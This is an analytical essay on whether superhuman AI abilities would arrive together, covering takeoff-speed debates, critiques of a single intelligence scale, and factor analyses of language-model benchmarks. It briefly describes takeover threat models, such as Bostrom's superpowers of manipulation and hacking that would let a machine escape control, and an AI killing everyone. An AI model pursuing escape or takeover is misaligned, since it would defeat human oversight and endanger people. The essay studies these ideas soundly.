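# Would superintelligence arrive as one package of capabilities? The skeptics' case against fast takeoff

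## The claim that superhuman abilities would arrive together

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field of thought. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often treat its arrival as a single event, in which one machine overtakes people in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion within a short period and leaves every rival behind. Some critics doubt that "smarter than humans" marks a definite point, while others expect great ability to come from many systems over many years.

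### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early version of this claim. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

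Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then match a human baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical successor. Good expected the same machines to speed up medicine and give useful political and economic advice, which assumes that a talent for science brings the other talents with it. His guess for the date was 1978. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he thought, computers with immense memory and little intelligence would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would look uninspired beside the work of gifted people. He thought there was probably no such ceiling.

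Much of the later literature uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the 2014 wording and then argues against it.

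Neither version is exact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adopted the 1998 wording in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* and acknowledged that "much" and "practically" are vague. The 2014 wording doesn't specify which domains are of interest. Bostrom's book also describes a higher level, "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A machine could outperform every individual physicist, lawyer and general and still fall well short of what billions of people can do together through their institutions.

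Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or group, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

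The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. A collective also needs tasks that can be divided into parts, and its members must spend time communicating. Bostrom held that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three could indirectly reach the same results.

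A collective superintelligence need not be a single mind. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. His 2014 scheme counts a group of smaller intellects as superintelligent if it performs well enough across very general domains. Such a group could in principle consist of a great many AI systems under different owners, rather than one machine in one laboratory.

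### Four claims in one

The picture of superintelligence as a single event combines four claims:

- Breadth: AI becomes superhuman in nearly every field, including the practical and social ones.
- One system: a single AI system holds all of these abilities.
- Joint arrival: the abilities pass the human level close together in time.
- Lead: the system, or the project that runs it, stands far ahead of everyone else.

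"Package claim" is a label of convenience for the conjunction of the four and not an established term.

Each of them can hold while others fail. Chess programs are far ahead of every human player but have no breadth. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, the cleverest of them could not find its way to city hall. AI could also have breadth without any single system having it. Suppose that one firm sells the best software for drug design, another for legal argument, another for logistics, and so on through the economy. AI would then outperform people nearly everywhere, although no firm's product did so on its own. Or one system might acquire every ability, but slowly, with superhuman mathematics a decade before superhuman management and two decades before superhuman surgery, so that people would have years to adjust to each. Or five laboratories might finish equally broad systems within the same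 few months, so that none would have a lead.

Even the number of systems can be unclear. Good pointed out that machines could exchange information much faster than a human committee can by talking, and that if they communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He supposed that the first two machines, one American and one Russian, would decide to join into one. We therefore learn little from counting machines unless we also know whether they act together and who controls them.

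A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. If breadth has a probability of 70 per cent, and each of the other three claims has a probability of 70 per cent given the earlier ones, the whole package has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and a defender of the package claim can reply that the four claims may share a cause. If a single insight led to general intelligence, or if an AI improved itself faster than outsiders could follow, the same event would produce breadth, joint arrival and a lead. Given one of them, the others would be nearly certain. Much of the dispute about fast takeoff is over whether any such common cause exists.

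The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast capability grows as well as on how long the lead is. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead has an advantage of a factor of 2 to the power *L/d*. A six-month lead is a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. MIRI expected other laboratories to be "only weeks or decades away" from a second superintelligence after the first, a range that includes both a near tie and total dominance. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects something close to a tie. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, lists among his premises that AI breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so that no single actor gains a lasting decisive advantage.

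### Speed, discontinuity and locality

"Takeoff" refers to the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate takeoff as one that lasts months or years, and a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

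The phrase "fast takeoff" also tends to refer to more than how long a takeoff lasts. Paul Christiano is a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he framed the question as whether advanced AI would look like a breakthrough within a small group, which he called "fast takeoff", or like a continuous acceleration spread across the economy. His contrast combines how long the takeoff lasts, whether it contains a jump and where it happens.

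For practical purposes, the speed of a takeoff depends on how much time institutions have to respond. A takeoff of a few years is fast by that standard, although it counts as moderate in Bostrom's scheme and Christiano has called it slow. Under Christiano's test, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world economic output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that doubled in four years, then in two, then in one would meet this test. Over those seven years it would grow to eight times its original size, which takes about seventy years at 3 per cent annual growth, while a legislature that needs three years to pass a law would have time for only two.

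A discontinuity is a single step equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress can be fast without one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is only slightly higher than the points a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Progress in the model is continuous, but the whole transition takes only about four years. Progress can also be discontinuous but slow overall. A field that gains one point a year on some scale might gain ten points in a day and then return to one point a year, which would give people a long time to absorb the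 jump.

A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world, rather than the whole economy speeding up together. Either kind could be fast or slow. If someone published a discovery that every large firm could copy within a month, the takeoff might be very fast without being local. A company that compounded a modest annual advantage for thirty years might cause a slow local takeoff.

The best-known disagreement in the field, between Christiano and MIRI, is mainly about whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the range of human intellectual ability, will be preceded by systems nearly as good, and less about whether takeoff lasts months or years. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already bring almost as much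 economic growth and military capability as the full AGI. The first full AGI would then arrive in a world that earlier systems had thoroughly changed, where rivals already owned something close to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has said he mainly expects economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. The two men could agree on the number of years between AGI and superintelligence and still disagree about how much warning governments and companies would get.

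### The main positions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, hold the view closest to the claim that superhuman abilities would arrive together. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI can far exceed human ability, possibly very quickly, and that humanity would lose a conflict with it.

Christiano expects rapid progress without a large jump, spread over many firms. He is a gradualist only by comparison, since he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued the gradualist side against Yudkowsky before Christiano did, expects AI to advance through many small innovations from many sources. He doubts that AGI will be a discrete product invented at a particular time and place.

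Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI could have a broad range of superhuman abilities but questions whether a single system would have them all. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes superhuman ability as a large collection of specialised services, which need not form one agent with its own goals. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect businesses and institutions to take decades to absorb it.

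The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute an earlier premise, that there is a single scale on which a machine could climb from below human level to above it. They think systems that mix superhuman and subhuman abilities are much more likely than a general superintelligence.

A person can hold any of these skeptical positions and still expect AI to become very capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for machines extremely proficient at a wide range of the work that professors and graduate students take pride in, and claim only that humans will probably keep some strengths. Drexler's services could together do nearly everything. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three disagreements: how capable AI will become, how quickly society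 will adopt it, and how quickly capability will grow once takeoff begins. They judge that differing definitions of AGI explain some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in the podcast interviews. They used language models to break the speakers' arguments into premises, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, opposing guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and seldom about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether the world could recover from a failure.

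## Whether "smarter than humans" can be defined

Some critics doubt that "smarter than humans", as the package claim uses it, has a definite meaning. If intelligence is not one quantity, there may be no human level for AI to pass, quickly or slowly.

### The objection to a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. "Linear" describes this ranking, not the pace of progress. A graph of an intelligence explosion, however steep, needs some quantity on the vertical axis.

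Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and every being succeeds with only a small share of them. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water, for example, and most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea. Giving each being a single score would require sorting all the goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can do this without arbitrary choices. They conclude that general intelligence varies along a great many dimensions, which do not reduce to one.

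To show how arbitrary the choices are, they imagine someone who lists the types of task, weights each one, measures a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a formula that marks the system down heavily if it is hopeless at something important. Under the resulting Model X, the system's intelligence might be 3.56. Someone else could build a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure.

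Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think measuring AI against humans solves the problem. The standard shifts because people stop counting an ability as a mark of real intelligence once machines have it, as happened with chess. The standard is also parochial, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody measures AI against them. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. People who are good at such puzzles may also tend to have other abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume the same of machines.

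A single scale would be less arbitrary if one underlying property governed performance across many domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that humans have several specific intellectual aptitudes but no all-purpose one, and they question whether picking out objects in a cluttered scene belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. This part of their case can be tested, because researchers can measure whether abilities correlate. A strong enough correlation would make some sets of weights easier to justify than others.

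Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it, and "strange" to the degree that it does not. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman insight and bizarre errors side by side even within one field. Their main example is image-recognition programs, which can mislabel a picture after researchers alter it too slightly for a person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that these programs respond consistently to features humans cannot see. They compare a machine that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle to a human falling for an optical illusion, whereas the linear model would place that machine far below us. They caution both camps against judging a system's general ability by a single silly error or a single brilliant test result.

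They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant systems" to mean AI that far exceeds humans in some applications and falls far below them in others. She includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. She reserves "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A savant system would have to get worse at some things to qualify, so AI might never pass through a humanlike stage. People waiting for that stage as a sign that superintelligence is near could therefore miss the approach of something very powerful.

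Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that humans will keep some strengths because AI and the brain have different architectures. This prediction does not follow from their definition of intelligence. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different pattern of abilities, but AI could still exceed humans at every ability. If a human scores 5 on each of four abilities, a machine that scores 40, 9, 300 and 12 has a very uneven profile but no weakness relative to the human.

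### Meaningless or only imprecise

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further, calling "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. If intelligence had a single dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but science offers no such ranking. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with humans on the top rung. Biologists have abandoned that picture because every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors.

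Kelly expects AI systems to exceed us in many dimensions but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after two hundred years of industry no one machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can beat us at running, lifting and cutting. He also cites the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise everything at once, and concludes that a general-purpose mind will always do worse than specialised ones.

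The maxim is sound when the competitors have equal resources. If each has 20 points to spread over four abilities, a generalist with 5 in each will lose to a specialist with 20 in one when they compete at the specialist's ability. But humans are generalists too. If a human is the 20-point generalist, a machine with 40 points could score 10 on every ability and beat the human at all four, even though it would lose to a 40-point specialist at that specialist's ability. Kelly's trade-off therefore gives a reason to expect specialised AI to beat general AI, but it doesn't show whether general AI can beat people. His industrial example is better evidence on that question, although engineers have had little reason to build one machine that runs, lifts and threads needles.

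*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Dated 1 April, it purports to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many such measures, the argument goes, any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. Kelly's argument has the same form, which proves too much, because it would also rule out calling a cargo ship larger than a person.

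The parody works against anyone who infers from the existence of many measures that all comparisons are empty, but it works less well against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny only that a non-arbitrary single scale exists. Geometry also ties measures of size together in a way that measures of intelligence may not be. Doubling every length of an object multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight. Even so, objects of different shapes can be hard to compare. Garfinkel and colleagues concede in a footnote that lamp posts already "exceed human size in narrow dimensions". A lamp post is taller than a heavy man but may weigh less, and asking which is really larger is as unhelpful as asking whether a savant system is really smarter than a person.

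In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander treats "strength" as shorthand for abilities that usually go together. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, since he would beat her at lifting, wrestling and gripping. But there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. Similarly, Alexander says, Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but nobody can settle whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven. He accepts that people would do well to drop the word "strength" if grip strength and arm strength were unrelated, but he thinks "intelligence" is worth keeping because human intellectual abilities do correlate.

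### Better at everything on a list

A comparison can be definite without a scale if one side is better at everything. Suppose we compare two machines, A and B, on four abilities, and a typical human scores 5 on each.

| | Scores on the four abilities | Total with equal weights | Total if the third ability counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 35 |
| A | 9, 9, 2, 4 | 24 | 30 |
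| B | 7, 6, 6, 6 | 25 | 43 |

With equal weights, A beats the human by 24 to 20. If the third ability counts four times as much as each of the others, A loses by 30 to 35. If the third ability has weight *w* and the others have weight 1, A's advantage is 7 − 3*w*, so A loses when *w* is greater than 7/3. A therefore wins at a weight of 2 and loses at a weight of 3. Nothing in the scores favours one weight over the other, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about machines like A.

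B, by contrast, beats the human on all four abilities, by 2, 1, 1 and 1 points, so any positive weights give it a higher total. So does any more complicated formula in which a higher score on any ability always raises the result, even one that penalizes incompetence severely. A point of one ability need not be worth as much as a point of another. Mathematicians say that B dominates the human. A defender of the concept of superintelligence can define it as dominance over humans on a stated list of abilities, by a large margin on each, without referring to a general quantity of intelligence.

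Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including A and the human, and A and B. It also fits Schneider's warning. If A gained 4 points on every ability, it would score 13, 13, 6 and 8, and would dominate the human without ever having resembled one.

### Who draws up the list

Leaving an ability off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the choice of abilities can be arbitrary in the same way that Chilson and Schwitzgebel found the weights to be. An employer would list the tasks of a job, a general would list planning, deception and logistics, and neither would include remembering acorns. The employer and the general would therefore have different "domains of interest" under Bostrom's definition.

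Whether B dominates also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. Suppose B's third ability is persuasion, where it scores 6 to the human's 5. That 6 might be the average of 9 for written persuasion and 3 for face-to-face persuasion. If the list has separate entries for the two, and the human scores 5 on both, B no longer dominates. Someone can therefore deny that B is smarter than humans by dividing abilities until a human advantage appears, or affirm it by merging them until the advantage disappears.

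A longer list makes dominance harder to achieve. If a machine had a 99 per cent chance of beating humans at each item, independently of the others, its chance of beating them at all 100 items on a list would be about 37 per cent. With 1,000 items it would be about 1 in 23,000. The chances would be much better, and the dominance reply stronger, if the same causes drove many abilities, because a machine that beat humans at one item would then usually beat them at the next.

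No system can dominate another across all possible environments if the two would act differently in some situation. We can describe one environment that rewards only what the first would do there and another that rewards only what the second would do, so each system beats the other somewhere. A comparison over all possible environments therefore has to assign weights to them.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a set of weights in 2007. Their universal measure of intelligence imagines a system placed in every environment that a computer program could describe. In each one it earns a reward between 0 and 1, and its intelligence is the weighted sum of the rewards it can expect:

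Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the system's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 13-bit description gives 1/8,192. The sum therefore favors simple environments but still counts complicated ones, and it makes no reference to humans.

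The weights still depend on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. Suppose one system succeeds only in the first of these two environments and another only in the second. The first system scores eight times as high. In a language that describes the second environment in 10 bits and the first in 13, the ranking reverses. The length of a program that translates one language into the other limits how much the weights can change, but even a 20-bit translator allows a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore turns the choice of weights into a choice of language, and the mathematics does not single out one language as correct. No general procedure can find the shortest program either, so nobody can calculate a system's exact score.

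A forecaster can choose a list of abilities to suit the question. Bostrom's book, for example, lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He chose them because he thought they would let a machine escape control and gain a decisive advantage. The claim that one system will exceed all humans in these six areas is fairly definite, whether or not they add up to intelligence in general, and much narrower than a claim about every field of thought.

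The forecaster must also say which humans the machine has to beat. B beats the typical human at all four abilities, but if the best specialist in each field scores 10, it beats none of them. Of Bostrom's two definitions, only the earlier one mentions the best human brains.

The word "virtually" allows exceptions, and it matters which ones. If "virtually all" of 100 domains means 95, one machine could meet the definition while failing at wine tasting and four similar pastimes. Another could meet it while failing at five things that most work requires, such as keeping long projects on course and noticing its own mistakes. Only the first would be likely to far surpass humans.

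Those who believe in superintelligence often reply to the linear-scale objection by comparing humans with chimpanzees, a comparison that depends on the same allowance for exceptions. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not one-dimensional. They cite *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis's critique of Bostrom, for this criticism. They also accept that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

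Alexander says that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, concedes this too but argues that the exceptions stop mattering at some point, because humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. On this reading, the gap between the two species is a difference in what each can do to the world and to the other.

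That is a coherent way to compare two kinds of mind, and it shows that one can be far ahead of the other in a sense that matters, even though intelligence has many dimensions. It does not show that AI will be that far ahead of humans, which would depend partly on what caused the first gap. It also replaces a claim about intelligence with one about power, and a more intelligent mind is not always more powerful.

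### Intelligence as a quantity that grows

A comparison with humans is not enough to define an intelligence explosion, because something has to grow. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor (2018) argues that Bostrom's case depends on shifting between three senses of "intelligence". The first is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. The second is a single measurable quantity of general cognitive effectiveness. The third is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

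The shift is easiest to see in the argument for rapid self-improvement. Like Good, Bostrom uses the first sense when he reasons that a superintelligence would also be better than humans at building AI. He then uses the second when he models intelligence as growing at a rate that depends on its current level, which produces exponential growth. Fodor argues that if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there is no single variable to put into Bostrom's equation. If it is one general quantity, he argues, a machine might have a lot of it and still be useless at designing AI, much as we can imagine a machine that passes IQ tests and does little else. Fodor also judges how likely four of Bostrom's outcomes are under each sense, though he calls these judgments vague and subjective.

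| Sense of "intelligence" | Quick takeoff | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | No change to goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human range of tasks | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Single quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Fodor's complaint is that no row makes every outcome likely. A machine with the whole human range of abilities would have the superpowers, but he thinks it would also reflect on its goals and would not settle for filling the universe with paperclips. A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have often had terrible aims.

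The commenter also answers the dilemma about growth by saying that an AI could improve several variables at once. For example, suppose that skill at writing software and skill at designing chips both start at 4, and that each rises every year by half the current level of the other. Both reach 6 after one year, 9 after two and 13.5 after three. This is exponential growth of 50 per cent a year, and the equations contain no variable for intelligence. Fodor is right that Bostrom needs an additional premise, but that premise could be that the skills used in AI research strengthen one another enough to sustain growth, rather than that intelligence is one quantity. If one of those skills did not improve, the growth might stall.

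An explosion in AI research skill would also not automatically bring superhuman persuasion or military strategy, so someone who defends the package claim in this way has to argue separately that the gains would extend to other skills.

Hanson attacked the idea of general self-improvement in "The Betterness Explosion", a short satire from 2011. Someone discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, wealth and work ethic, and then the theory itself. After several rounds he can run a better business, win elections or raise a better army, and he may soon rule the world, so it is very important that the first person with a good theory of betterness be nice. When the podcaster Richard Hanania read the piece aloud to him in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* and asked him to explain it, Hanson answered that some abstractions, such as "better", sum up our hopes without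 corresponding to anything real that we could adjust like a knob. In one sense the retailer Walmart is highly intelligent, since its employees can do many mental tasks between them, but this is a general capacity much like wealth, and Walmart can't become rich by deciding to.

A critic in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson published the satire, called the analogy a straw man. Nothing improves both a cup of tea and a car, the critic wrote, but many kinds of intelligent behaviour might depend on the same mechanisms, which an engineer could improve. According to the critic, Hanson had replied that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power". If Hanson accepts that such theories can exist, he can no longer call the idea incoherent, and the dispute is over how much a general insight would achieve compared with many specific ones. Another commenter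 doubted that anyone would need a theory. If the mind were software, an engineer could add some neurons, check whether it ran mazes better and keep the change if it did.

Alexander's essay suggests that engineers have already found such a knob, because larger neural networks with more computing power and training data tend to get better at many tasks together. GPT-4, for example, outperforms GPT-2 on both verbal and mathematical tests. If a network became better than people at designing chips, it could help to build still larger networks. Alexander claims only that this makes an intelligence explosion a coherent idea, not that one will happen. Hanson's question about the knob then becomes the more specific question of which abilities improve as developers scale up networks, and by how much.

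### What is left of the incoherence charge

The charge holds against anyone who treats intelligence as a number without saying how to measure it. In the conversation with Hanson, Hanania paraphrased believers in a fast takeoff as expecting an AI to go from an IQ of 200 to one of 5,000 in a millisecond. An IQ score gives a person's place in a human population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a normal curve, a score of 200 would belong to about one person in 75 billion, which is more people than are alive. A score of 5,000 doesn't correspond to a place in any population. Phrases such as "twice as intelligent as a human" have the same defect unless the speaker names a measure. There is also no exact moment when AI in general reaches the human level, because different reasonable lists and weights would put it at different times.

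"Smarter than humans" has a definite meaning once someone has fixed the list of abilities, the level of detail and the humans to beat, so the stronger charge that the phrase is meaningless fails. Each part of the package claim then becomes a matter of fact. Each ability has a date, perhaps still in the future, when the best AI overtakes the chosen humans. Breadth is the share of the list on which AI has overtaken them, and joint arrival is a matter of how close together the dates fall. Observers can check whether the same system has all the abilities and how far behind its nearest rival is. Different lists may give different answers, and a forecast that comes true on most lists deserves more weight than one that comes true only on a carefully chosen list.

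The prediction that humans will keep some advantages is testable too. AGI Friday defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer identify ways in which AI is less capable than humans. One reader replied that this point may never come. The reader expects AI systems, however skilled, to do some things that look incredibly dumb and harm their own aims, just as clever people fall for conspiracy theories. They may learn to work around their weaknesses, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will run into tasks it does badly. The reader still thinks AI could threaten human survival, but expects the danger to look weirder than a machine that smoothly solves every problem.

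## Whether abilities rise together across AI models

A machine would be more likely to beat people at every item on a long list if the same causes drove many of its abilities. Researchers have looked for such causes by giving many AI models the same tests, and models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. Whether this supports the package claim depends on why the scores are correlated, because a correlation between mathematics and law across many models doesn't show that a model improving at mathematics will also improve at law.

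### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means the scores on one test predict the scores on the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means they don't help predict them. When all the correlations are positive, psychologists call the pattern a "positive manifold".

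The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as any single number can. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so *K* tests have a total variance of *K*. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share of that total is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With ten tests, the first component's share of the variance is 55 per cent if all the correlations are 0.5 and 82 per cent if they are 0.8. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 10 per cent, or somewhat more in a small sample, where some correlations arise by chance. Analysts therefore compare their results with random tables of the same size, a check known as parallel analysis, and keep only the components that are larger than chance would normally produce.

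Principal component analysis uses all the variation in the test scores, including variation specific to a single test. Factor analysis in the strict sense first sets aside that test-specific variation, which might come from a confusing answer format, and analyses only the variation that the tests share. A factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the shared variance is therefore not directly comparable with a component that accounts for 75 per cent of the total variance.

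### Why human test scores correlate

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the later research. *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human scores. It also predicts educational attainment and performance at work, and separately designed sets of tests yield versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95. Krakauer distinguishes the correlation between test scores, which few people dispute, from the claim that a single thing in the mind produces it.

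Spearman thought *g* reflected mental energy, a shared resource that the mind could use for any task. Arthur Jensen looked instead for one underlying property of the brain, such as its processing speed or efficiency. Others have identified *g* with a particular network of brain regions.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general capacity. He supposed that each test draws on a sample from a large pool of small, independent mental processes. If every test used a random 500 out of 1,000 such processes, any two tests would share about 250 of them, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. For ten tests, the formula above gives a first component with 55 per cent of the variance, well within the human range. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway have proposed a more recent theory of overlapping processes. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006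 that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop, as when a child who reads well learns more from a science book.

These three theories could all produce the same table of correlations, but they predict different results if someone could alter a mind directly. More mental energy would raise every score. Improving one of Thomson's thousand processes would slightly raise scores on about half of the tests. If van der Maas is right, training one skill would gradually improve others.

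### The general factor in AI models

In an early large study of AI models, published in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates and analysed the remaining 591 on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), they had hoped to sort the tests into categories from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get a statistical model with such categories to fit the data. They concluded that the factor measured achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little sign that the language models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

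In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They had only 29 models, and their solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science. The factors were also not independent, as comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method of profiling AI abilities, studies disagree about the number of factors partly because their tests do not cover enough of the relevant abilities. The number also depends on the rule used to count factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study that used a different rule and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

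Studies of newer models still find one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the total variance in scores, every benchmark depended heavily on it, and parallel analysis supported keeping only that one.

Zhu analysed the 96 leaderboard entries that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks as of 6 July 2026. Each entry is one model at one setting of reasoning effort, so a few models appear more than once. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the total variance. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks that require many steps with software tools. Before looking at the results, Zhu predicted that these four would form a separate factor once he adjusted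 for the models' release dates. The prediction failed because parallel analysis kept only one factor.

This failure is evidence for breadth. The models that led on the academic tests mostly led on the economic ones too, whereas a skeptic might have expected skill at exam questions to be a poor predictor of skill at office work. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because the economic benchmarks are also tests with automated or standardised scoring, and Zhu notes that his analysis cannot show whether they predict performance in real jobs.

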